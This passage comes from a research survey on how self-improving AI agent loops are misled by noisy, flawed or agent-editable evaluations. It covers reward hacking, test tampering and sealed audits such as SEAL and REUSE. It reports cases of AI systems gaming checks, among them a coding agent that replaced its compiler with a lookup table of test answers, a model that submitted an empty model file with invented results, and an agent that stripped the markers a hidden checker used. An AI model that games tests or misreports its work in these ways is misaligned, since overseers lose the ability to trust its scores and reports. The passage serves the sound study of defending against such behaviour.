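If noise is the cause, reducing it should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite in which the loop averaged each candidate's score on each task over 16 validation attempts. The mean final test score was 64.4%, compared with 61.4% when the loop used one attempt, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, although the mean rose by only three points and validation took sixteen times as many attempts.

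Measuring the agent's behaviour during a task, such as how often its check commands show their error messages properly, takes less compute. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times lower than that of pass-or-fail results. But an agent can score well on it without solving more tasks, so a loop that selected on it would replace a regressional problem with a possible causal one.

These results may not carry over to programs with deterministic scores, such as code for graphics processors. Scoring one of these programs again gives nearly the same result, and Zeng and colleagues note that searches for such programs have shown steadier gains.

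#### An unchanged agent with a changing score

Li and colleagues measured the same noise by scoring an agent built on DeepSeek v4 Pro four times on the same 40 coding tasks without letting it change. They repeated this with three random seeds, and the gaps between the highest and lowest scores were 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. With two other models, the gap ranged from 2.5 to 15.0 points. A loop that compared only its first and last scores could have reported several of these differences as progress.

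They therefore credit a method only with its excess, which is its gain minus the change in the unmodified agent's score under the same seed. The excess must also be larger than the gap between that agent's highest and lowest scores. On DeepSeek, seven of nine combinations of method and seed passed. No method passed on every seed of all three models.

Even this test can be too easy to pass. With the first seed, the unchanged agent fell by 7.5 points between its first and last scoring, and the gap was also 7.5 points, so any method whose own score rose at all would have passed. The unchanged DeepSeek agent's score fell with all three seeds, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek looked better than the other two models. Averaging several scorings before and after the changes would be a safer comparison.

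### Shortcuts that raise nearly every score

Zeng and colleagues expected the biggest reported gains to come from something that helps on most tasks at once, because noise hides small improvements but not large ones. To audit such gains, they added one sentence to the original agents and separately repaired the scoring, and the results confirmed their expectation.

The results satisfy both parts of the test for causal Goodhart. Adding the sentence alone reproduced most of the gain, so the sentence was enough to cause that much. Fixing the scoring without changing the agents' instructions removed most of the gain, so the sentence had worked mainly through a flaw in the scoring. Luck is an unlikely explanation because Zeng and colleagues averaged between two and sixteen scorings per task. The effect also doesn't require extreme optimisation, since it appears as soon as someone adds the sentence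 to the original agent.

The results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, show the kinds of flaw involved:

| Benchmark | Flaw in the scoring | Reported gain | Gain from one sentence | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Accepts only a bare whole number | +55.3 | +54.7 | +1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Treats every formula as an empty cell | +31.1 | +29.0 | +6.7 |
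| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice questions on recent theorems) | One recurring option is always correct | +27.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Rejects correct answers in different words | +23.3 | +18.2 | +5.8 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | Requires a nearly exact text match | +21.0 | +18.9 | −0.2 |

These are mostly cases of what Manheim and Garrabrant call intermediary intervention. A correct answer raises the score only if it is in a form the grader can read. The added sentence changes that form directly, without changing the agent's ability in mathematics or reading.

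On the mathematics benchmark, the loop both found a shortcut and improved its wording. The benchmark's recurring option states that one of the other options is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. It appears in 85 of the 177 questions and is correct in all 85. A one-sentence instruction to choose it had little effect on GPT-5.4 nano. The evolved instructions gave a reason for choosing it, made it the default and repeated the advice just before the final answer. With them, the model chose the option in 67% of the test questions where it was correct, compared with 4% without them.

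Some large gains were real, even though they came from a single change. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite harness code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this setting. The audit found no flaw in ALFWorld's scoring. On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair, because the evolved instructions also helped the agent find relevant articles.

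A repaired test can still have shortcuts. On SpreadsheetBench, agents score higher if they follow the rule of writing computed values into cells instead of formulas. With the original grader, this rule adds about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. The repaired grader recalculates formulas with LibreOffice, which does not support every spreadsheet function, so the rule still adds about 6 points. Only 2 of the 12 agents evolved under the repaired grader followed it. On a validation set of 39 tasks, 6 points is two or three tasks, about the size of the noise.

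A noisy check misses small shortcuts for the same reason it misses small improvements. This suggests that operators who reduce the noise without also repairing the tests will find more shortcuts along with more improvements.

### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

A fixed suite can also become too easy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programs they must write from scratch, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents receive a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should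 pass both sets.

Nearly all agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three search strategies. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

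The most common failure was feature isolation. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each feature separately, so the part that grouped rows did not recognise columns from a joined table. This fits extremal Goodhart. While agents still fail many single-feature tests, passing more of them probably indicates a better database. Once every agent passes nearly all of them, the remaining differences in quality lie in how the features work together, which the visible tests do not measure.

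The compiler task produced a more deliberate failure. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

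This is adversarial Goodhart, because the agent used its knowledge of the tests to pass them and abandoned the task they were meant to measure. The selection rule worked as designed. A self-modifying agent searching over versions of itself could discard a real improvement in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. This is too broad, because an honest agent that can write single features but cannot combine them will also show a gap, and deliberate exploits were rare. One way to distinguish reward hacking from a lack of skill is to add visible tests that combine features. On the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to combine features but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points,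 and on several others it hardly changed, which suggests that the agent lacked the skill.

The largest gaps persisted throughout the runs and often grew as the agents kept searching. The search strategy made a difference, but no strategy was best for every agent.

#### When agents exploit the check

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured deliberate exploitation more directly by logging what 13 models did on tasks that had both an honest solution and shortcuts. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine-learning pipeline. It read the script that checks submissions and saw that the script never loads the trained model. Without editing the script, it then submitted an empty model file and invented results, which passed every automatic check.

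Exploit rates ranged from 0% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One type of exploit was tailoring work to the visible tests, for example by hard-coding answers. Skipping or faking required steps was more common, at 31% of all exploits. Thaman then restricted which files the agents could read, protected the scoring files, checked each step and tightened the accepted formats. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

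Cheating rates rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the shortcuts unchanged. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, although the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. In any loop that reuses the same tasks, an agent that has learned to solve the easy ones can raise its score only on the hard ones, where cheating is most attractive.

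Thaman's models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven more recent agents on machine-learning tasks and counted 57.1% of their runs as reward hacking. That rate is much higher than Thaman's, but the two are not comparable because the benchmark's designers planted the shortcuts on purpose. Asking the agents to consider whether their results were valid lowered the *BAITBENCH* rate by only 6.2 points, and the agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

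Cheating can make a benchmark score nearly meaningless. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. A loop that counts every passed test as a success uses the counting method that rewards cheating most.

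### What a total score hides

A total score can rise even though the agent has lost abilities. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with the agents they evolved from. The sixteen came from four methods, each applied to two harnesses on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 banking tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and a task counted as covered if the agent solved it at least once.

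All sixteen agents gained some tasks and lost others. One agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10, and its average success on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points. Another gained two tasks and lost five on Terminal-Bench 2, but its average still rose by 2.7 points because it became more reliable on the tasks it could do.

Part of this turnover is probably noise. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so two sets of eight attempts by the same unchanged agent would give different results for that task almost half the time. The losses still deserve attention. Wang and colleagues compared individual attempts and traced some of the losses to agents that stopped too early or passed incorrect arguments to their tools.

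Whether such a loss is a Goodhart effect depends on what the operators want. If every task matters equally, gaining 13 tasks and losing 10 is a small improvement, and the total correctly reflects this. If users depend on the old tasks, the total underweights their loss. The loss could be more serious for a self-modifying agent if the missing ability was one it needed to edit its own code.

Rejecting any candidate that does noticeably worse on old tasks can also mean rejecting the best candidate available. Wang and colleagues replayed past decisions under such a rule, which required a higher average and no more than a small average loss compared with the incumbent. The loops' original rules had kept the best available candidate in 15 of the 16 cases, but the stricter rule kept it in only six. Their own method, AGE, is milder and considers lost tasks only when choosing between parents with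 equal scores. It lost between one and five tasks per setting, compared with two to eight for the method it modifies, but it also changed three other steps of the loop, so the milder rule may not account for the whole difference.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A score can differ from true value for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law, such as flawed tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that guided the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

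This fault exists before the first round of optimisation and affects even an agent that no loop has selected. Its main effect is false rejection, because a change that lets the agent solve one of these problems earns no credit. If a test rejects every correct solution, it lowers the scores of the candidate and the incumbent equally, so the comparison stays fair but the loop has fewer useful tasks. Tests that reject only some correct solutions do more harm, because they favour candidates that happen to write code the way the test expects. A loop that keeps selecting those candidates will produce causal Goodhart.

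Rescoring a candidate does not reveal a faulty test, because the test gives the same wrong result each time. Someone has to read the test and the solutions it rejected.

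## Tests and scoring code that the agent can edit

In some loops, the agent is responsible for correcting faulty tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, explain that a person cannot rewrite the whole specification after every change, so the agent maintains the tests along with the code. In other loops, the agent is not meant to change the scoring program but can, because the program is in a folder that the agent can write to. In both situations, a higher score may mean that the agent improved, or only that the measurement changed.

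### Two sources of a higher score

Let M be the old scoring and M′ the scoring after the agent has edited it. The loop compares the candidate's score under M′ with the incumbent's score under M, and the difference has two parts:

M′(candidate) − M(incumbent) = [M(candidate) − M(incumbent)] + [M′(candidate) − M(candidate)]

The first bracket is the change in the agent, as measured by the old scoring, and the second is the change in the scoring. Suppose the imaginary coding agent passes 50% of its tests and then edits both its code and the tests. The new version passes 70% of the new tests but only 52% of the old ones. Two percentage points of the gain come from the change in the agent and 18 from the change in the tests, but no one can calculate this split if the loop records only the 50% and 70% scores.

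Manheim and Garrabrant call a gain of the second kind "metric manipulation", a form of causal Goodhart. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* builds a toy problem of this type, where an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "criterion change" for any change to the evaluator or to the definition of success, and separates it from changes to the agent's code and from changes to the procedure that proposes improvements.

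Operators can remove the second bracket by scoring both versions with the old tests, but this also blocks legitimate repairs to the tests. If the old tests rejected correct fixes, repairing the tests would raise the score without changing the agent, and such a repair could account for all 18 points. Some designers want the evaluator to improve alongside the agent, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this by freezing each evaluator for a stretch of the run.

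Formal proofs have the same weak point. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The compiler rejects a change that breaks one of the harness's theorems but accepts a change that rewrites the theorem. *L3M* therefore recommends that someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate permission.

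### Locking the scoring program

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents edited scoring code within their reach, and what happened when the operators locked it. The agents improved machine-learning models for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment, rather than modifying themselves. Their workspace contained the training script, the evaluation script and the data. The score came from the evaluation script in the workspace in two of the four conditions, and from a clean copy outside it in the other two. The prompt asked the agents only to improve the metric.

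The agents tried to edit the evaluation in half of the episodes. The edits took effect only when the workspace script, rather than the clean copy, produced the score, and many of the scores it reported were well above the true ones. Locking increased the median running time by 25–31%.

The 50% rate is poor evidence about how often current agents would do this. Both models were small and old (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion), and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt. The rate was also the same for both models, and the experiment used equal numbers of two kinds of agent, so possibly one kind edited the script every time and the other never did. The result about locking depends much less on the model, because no edit inside the workspace can change a copy outside it. Atinafu and Cohen did not consider agents that break out of the workspace.

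In tests with scripted attacks, each defence alone gave only narrow protection. Locking the scoring did not stop a script from using the test data during training, and blocking access to the test data did not stop changes to the scoring. Only the condition with both defences stopped both attacks.

### A hidden scorer that reads the agent's own records

Protecting the scoring program does not help if the agent still writes the records that the program reads. This happened in the side experiment where Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When the model had a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it invented a test run in which all six tests passed.

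Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to one point per task if the log contained no invented tool use, and up to a second point if it then used tools in every call to the model. To detect invented calls, the agent's code attached markers to real tool use. A checking function then searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model had imitated a tool call. The agents could not see this function.

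Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 through partial fixes, such as removing invented tool output from the text. Another got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer produced the markers that the checking function used to detect the fault, although it had been instructed not to change them. The fault itself remained.

A comment in the code describes the edit as a switch to a structured log format, so the agent may have been tidying up rather than trying to deceive anyone, but the effect on the score was the same. The agent had not touched the checking function, so comparing that function before and after the change would have shown no difference. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming more often when the agents could read the checking function, so hiding it did have some effect. A better repair might be to have the sandbox record tool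 calls, so that the evidence doesn't pass through code that the agent can edit.

### Agents that write their own tests

Guo and colleagues studied a loop in which the agent openly controls its tests. Each run began with a weak Atari-playing program, called the policy, and a file of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current policy, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the policy and the tests. The model's weights never changed. The self-score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is usually the share of the agent's own tests that the policy passes.

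True performance was measured separately, as the policy's average score over thirty complete games. The agent never saw these results. The games also ran under altered conditions, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

Seven models each played five games, for 35 model-game pairs. With no protection, all 35 ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the policies played worse than random moves. Qwen3.6-Plus scored below random in every game, although its self-scores never fell below 0.92. On Seaquest, GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score but a game score of 0, while random play earns 68.4.

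Six of the 15 failures are on Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21.0 and random play averages −20.7, so they are less dramatic than they sound. The altered conditions also make the comparison hard on the agents, since a careful human tester who didn't know about them might have missed the same problems. Even so, almost all the self-scores were high, which made them nearly useless for telling good policies from bad ones.

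Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways the runs failed. In some, the agent never found a good policy, but its tests were already passing, so it had no reason to keep looking. In others, it found a good policy and later overwrote it, while the tests changed to fit the new one. They report that weaker models tend to lose good strategies and that stronger models are more stable but misjudge the hidden conditions. The final scores support this only loosely; for example, GPT-5.5 finished below DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout.

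#### Rules for the agent's tests

An obvious response is to leave the tests with the agent but restrict how it may change them. Guo and colleagues tried two such rules on Breakout. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter. The other required the policy to beat a trivial baseline. They also tried a self-test gate, which can reject a candidate on the basis of the agent's own tests and then keeps the previous policy and tests. SEAL, in the last two columns, adds an audit that the agent does not control. The values are average game scores over three runs:

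| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat trivial baseline | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
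| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player scores 30.5. Under each of the first two rules, four of the six models did worse than with no protection. Final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00.

Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent, which is the comparison that matters. An agent can write harder and harder tests about situations that rarely come up in a real game. It can also easily beat a trivial baseline while losing most of what the previous version could do.

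#### The sealed audit

SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, makes that comparison with games that the agent neither chooses nor sees. The agent still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps. In each round, the harness plays the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games and computes their average audit scores, b for the incumbent and c for the candidate. It accepts the candidate if

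c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where δ_min is a fixed allowance and ρ is an allowance in proportion to the incumbent's score. Otherwise it restores the incumbent's policy and tests together. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted its candidate. The audit games are separate from the thirty games used to measure true performance, which never affect a decision.

The rule blocks only clear losses and does not require improvement. Small losses can add up because each candidate is compared with the latest incumbent. If ρ were 5%, ten accepted candidates that each lowered the audit score by the full 5% would cut it by about 40% in total.

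All six models did better with SEAL than without protection. But the comparison did not control for the number of proposals, so some of the gain could come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on Breakout with four models and the same number of proposals in each condition. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL.

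The self-test gate alone gained 6.2 points, compared with 7.7 for SEAL, and the 1.5-point difference, measured across four models and one game, may be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from being able to reject a candidate and go back to an earlier policy. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but without protection the final policy was on average 6.9 points below the best one found, compared with 0.5 for the self-test gate and 0.4 for SEAL.

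The two experiments gave different results for the self-test gate. In the first, the gate did no better on average than no protection for the five models that finished. The second is probably the better guide because it controls for search effort, but it is also smaller. Guo and colleagues conclude that some external acceptance boundary is necessary, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The results do show that a policy can survive much better when the loop keeps the old version until a new one passes some test.

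In twelve further pairs of model and game, agents with SEAL did better than agents without protection in nine, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were on Pong, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 scored −21 with or without SEAL because they never found a good policy for the audit to protect.

#### Revealing the audit scores

The last column of the table shows the results when the agent received the audit's numerical scores after each rejection. This lowered the final score for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro dropped the most, from 35.1 to 12.7, but the three SEAL runs behind the 35.1 varied very widely. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time.

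The likely explanation is that a number gives the agent something to optimise. A bare rejection shows that the candidate was worse but not by how much, so the agent has less information about which features the audit rewards. The number would also help with honest debugging, but here that benefit did not make up for the harm.

#### When the audit is wrong

In one longer SEAL run, the audit led the loop to replace a policy with a worse one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a Breakout policy with an audit score of 12.7 and a true score of 17.6. The next candidate scored 14.2 on the audit, so the loop accepted it, but its true score was 13.8. The loop then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, so the true score stayed at 13.8.

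This is a false acceptance by a check that the agent could neither edit nor see. An audit on a limited number of games has random error, so regressional Goodhart can still occur. The audit games may also have rewarded something that mattered less in the final evaluation. The run still compares well with an unprotected run by the same model. In that run, the true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while nearly all of the agent's own tests passed throughout.

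### A limit on what the agent's evidence can reveal

Guo and colleagues also give a lower bound on the errors of any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. Let α be the probability of rejecting a candidate that is no worse, and β the probability of accepting one that is worse. Then

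α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if good and bad changes produce identical evidence and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them. These errors differ slightly from false rejection and false acceptance as defined earlier, because here a change with no effect counts as good.

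A gate accepts a candidate whenever the evidence falls in some set R, so α = 1 − P₊(R) and β = P₋(R). Their sum is 1 − [P₊(R) − P₋(R)], and by definition the bracketed difference cannot exceed the total variation distance between P₊ and P₋.

Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass for 99% of good candidates and 94% of bad ones. The distance is 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting every candidate that passes gives α = 0.01 and β = 0.94. A stricter gate can lower β, but only by rejecting more good candidates. If the loop instead uses an outside test that 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones pass, the distance is 0.6. Accepting every candidate that passes then gives α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, for a total of 0.4.

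The bound holds regardless of who wrote the tests, and it applies equally to SEAL if P₊ and P₋ describe the audit's results. Who wrote the tests matters because an agent testing its own work can make the two distributions more alike. An agent with a wrong idea of how the ball bounces will probably build that idea into both the policy and the tests, so the tests pass whether or not the policy works. But self-written tests can also be informative, which is why Guo and colleagues call their result conditional. The self-test gate performed well in the matched comparison, which suggests that the agents' tests contained some useful evidence.

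### Looking for tampering in recorded runs

The experiments so far show that edits to the measurement can mislead a loop. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* asks how common such edits are in the published runs of existing systems. It classifies each suspicious edit on two axes:

- The functional role is the part of the loop in which the fault occurs: running a version, evaluating it, selecting among versions, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds.
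- The obligation is the condition that the edit violates. There are seven, including valid measurement, records that match what happened, correct procedure, respect for access limits and completeness.

For example, an edit that overwrites a computed accuracy with 100% before saving it is a recording fault and violates the obligation that records match what happened. Neither axis depends on what the model intended or whether the edit raised the score. This makes the labels easier to apply, since an auditor needs only the code before and after the change. It also means the category includes ordinary bugs.

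To test possible auditors, the researchers needed edits for which the correct verdict was known. They took real changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol then inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the style of the model that wrote them.

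Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at judging a marked piece of code, getting 90.4% right. Finding the tampering in a whole change was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found only 24.8% but wrongly flagged almost none. A small Qwen model trained for the task found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits. Even the best auditors named the right obligation for only about six in ten tampered edits when they had to find the tampering first.

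The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna for the published runs, which cost about a thirtieth as much as Sol for this task. Besides the self-modifying systems, they included ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
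| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These percentages are rough because they all come from one auditor, Luna. On the seeded edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The 6.3% is a rate per edit, but the table counts iterations, which can each contain many edits. If Luna checked ten harmless edits independently at this rate, it would flag at least one of them 48% of the time. The rate of false flags on ordinary edits is probably lower, since the researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering. Luna also missed about a quarter of the seeded tampering, and such misses lower the figures in the table. The true share of iterations with tampering could therefore be well above or below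 those figures.

It is also unclear how many of the findings affected the score that the loop uses. In the *Hyperagents* runs, 59% of the findings concern evaluation, but the agent cannot change the official evaluator. Many of these findings presumably involve code that the agent wrote to track its own performance. Errors in that code could mislead the proposer about what to try next, but they would not directly change the loop's score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest group of findings (30%) concerns recording, which is also the part of the harness that the missing markers belong to.

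More worryingly, in both the *Hyperagents* and Darwin Gödel Machine runs, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent, 80 to 100 iterations later. The loop had many chances to remove them but did not, as one would expect if they never lowered the score.

Tampering can persist without having helped these agents win. If more than half of all changes contain a finding, a long ancestry will contain several even if findings have no effect on selection. Testing whether tampering raises scores would require comparing how often changes with and without findings became ancestors of the best agent, or removing the flagged edits from that agent and scoring it again.

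## Held-out tasks and how often they can be reused

An agent can store answers only to tasks that it or its proposer has seen, so a loop can hold some tasks back and test each candidate on them. This check would catch the lookup table that Codex submitted as a compiler, because it failed every hidden test. The check will miss a shortcut that also works on new tasks, such as giving answers in the one format that a grader accepts.

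Many published results lack even this protection. Chen and colleagues found that only 60% of 90 studies describing their systems as recursively self-improving report results on tasks that played no part in selection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise methods that use a benchmark's test cases to search for a better harness and then report the final score on the same benchmark. Such a search also gets many attempts at each task. When they gave simpler methods a comparable budget for extra attempts, the evolved harnesses did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and their gains carried over poorly to held-out tasks. On other benchmarks, also with matched budgets, harnesses evolved for particular tasks did beat the search baseline, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

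To stop a bad change, a loop has to consult the held-out tasks during the search, and it usually has only one set.

### How a sealed set leaks

Luck can cause false acceptances in two ways, whether the loop reuses one set of tasks or gets fresh tasks in every round. The loop may pick the best of several candidates, which favours the one with the luckiest score. It may also run many tests, so that some worthless changes pass by chance. If it tests 200 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept about ten of them. The standard remedy for both problems is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. For 200 rounds with eight candidates each and a total permitted error of 5%, each comparison gets an error level of about 0.003%.

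The third way is adaptation to earlier results. The correction assumes that nobody used the test tasks to design the candidates. But a candidate in round ten depends on nine earlier decisions, which depended on the tasks. This is a problem even if the proposer learns only which candidates the loop accepted.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) constructs a proposer that exploits repeated use of the same held-out tasks. It gives each candidate a small real improvement and a worthless feature. Whether the candidate passes depends partly on whether the feature happens to do well on those tasks, so the accepted candidates carry features that do well on them by chance. The last candidate strengthens all of those features at once and adds nothing useful. Suppose there are sixteen features, each with a chance advantage of one standard error. If their effects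 are independent and add up, the combined change has an advantage of four of its own standard errors. A single worthless change would do that well by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

A language model is unlikely to do this deliberately, but any proposer that builds on accepted changes does a milder version of it. The practical effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and of competitions on the website Kaggle found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

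Two designs from 2015 limit how much information leaks from the sealed set. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lets an analyst compare results on training and held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* protects competition leaderboards by releasing a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. SEAL, the sealed audit for Atari-playing programs, reveals only the decision, which worked better for most models than revealing the scores.

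### REUSE: a guarantee for the whole run

Withholding scores reduces how much information leaks about the sealed tasks, but decisions about candidates still reveal some. Sun and colleagues account for this in REUSE, a method for testing candidates repeatedly on one fixed set of sealed tasks.

In each round, the proposer writes K candidates using separate development data and the record of past decisions. The loop then runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same n sealed tasks and looks only at the contested tasks, where one succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate wins n₊ of the M contested tasks, the test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

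π = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊)

This is a paired sign test. A candidate passes if π is small enough. If several pass, the loop accepts the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer learns only which candidate the loop accepted, if any.

What counts as small enough depends on the error budget. Because decisions are the only information that leaves the sealed set, the possible histories can be counted. After t − 1 rounds with p acceptances, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ of them, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the acceptances happened. Each possible history determines the next candidates without any further information from the sealed tasks. REUSE divides the total error α among all the comparisons that could arise under any history, so that each one gets

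δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

where w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). In the experiments, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

With probability at least 1 − α, every change that the loop accepts during the whole run is then a true improvement on the kind of task in the sealed set. This holds for any proposer under two assumptions:

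- The sealed tasks are a random sample from the task distribution, independent of the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's random choices.
- Information from the sealed tasks reaches the search only through the decisions.

A public benchmark may violate the first assumption, because the underlying model may have seen it in training. The second assumption needs particular care with self-modifying agents, because the candidate works on the sealed tasks. If it can save notes while working, the next proposer may read them. The harness therefore has to test a disposable copy and delete everything the copy writes.

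#### How large a gain the test can detect

The guarantee makes false acceptances rare by demanding strong evidence, so it also causes false rejections. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on a share d of the tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

Δ_min = √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

With a total error of 5%, eight candidates per round, and a loop in its tenth round that has already accepted two changes, δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about two in a billion, and ln(2/δ) is about 20.7. If the two versions differ on 20% of tasks, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 6.4 percentage points with 2,000 sealed tasks and 2.9 points with 10,000. The formula is a large-sample approximation. A candidate whose true gain is exactly at the threshold passes only about two times in three.

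The same calculation for other stages of a run shows how the threshold rises:

| Stage of the run | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, eight candidates | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
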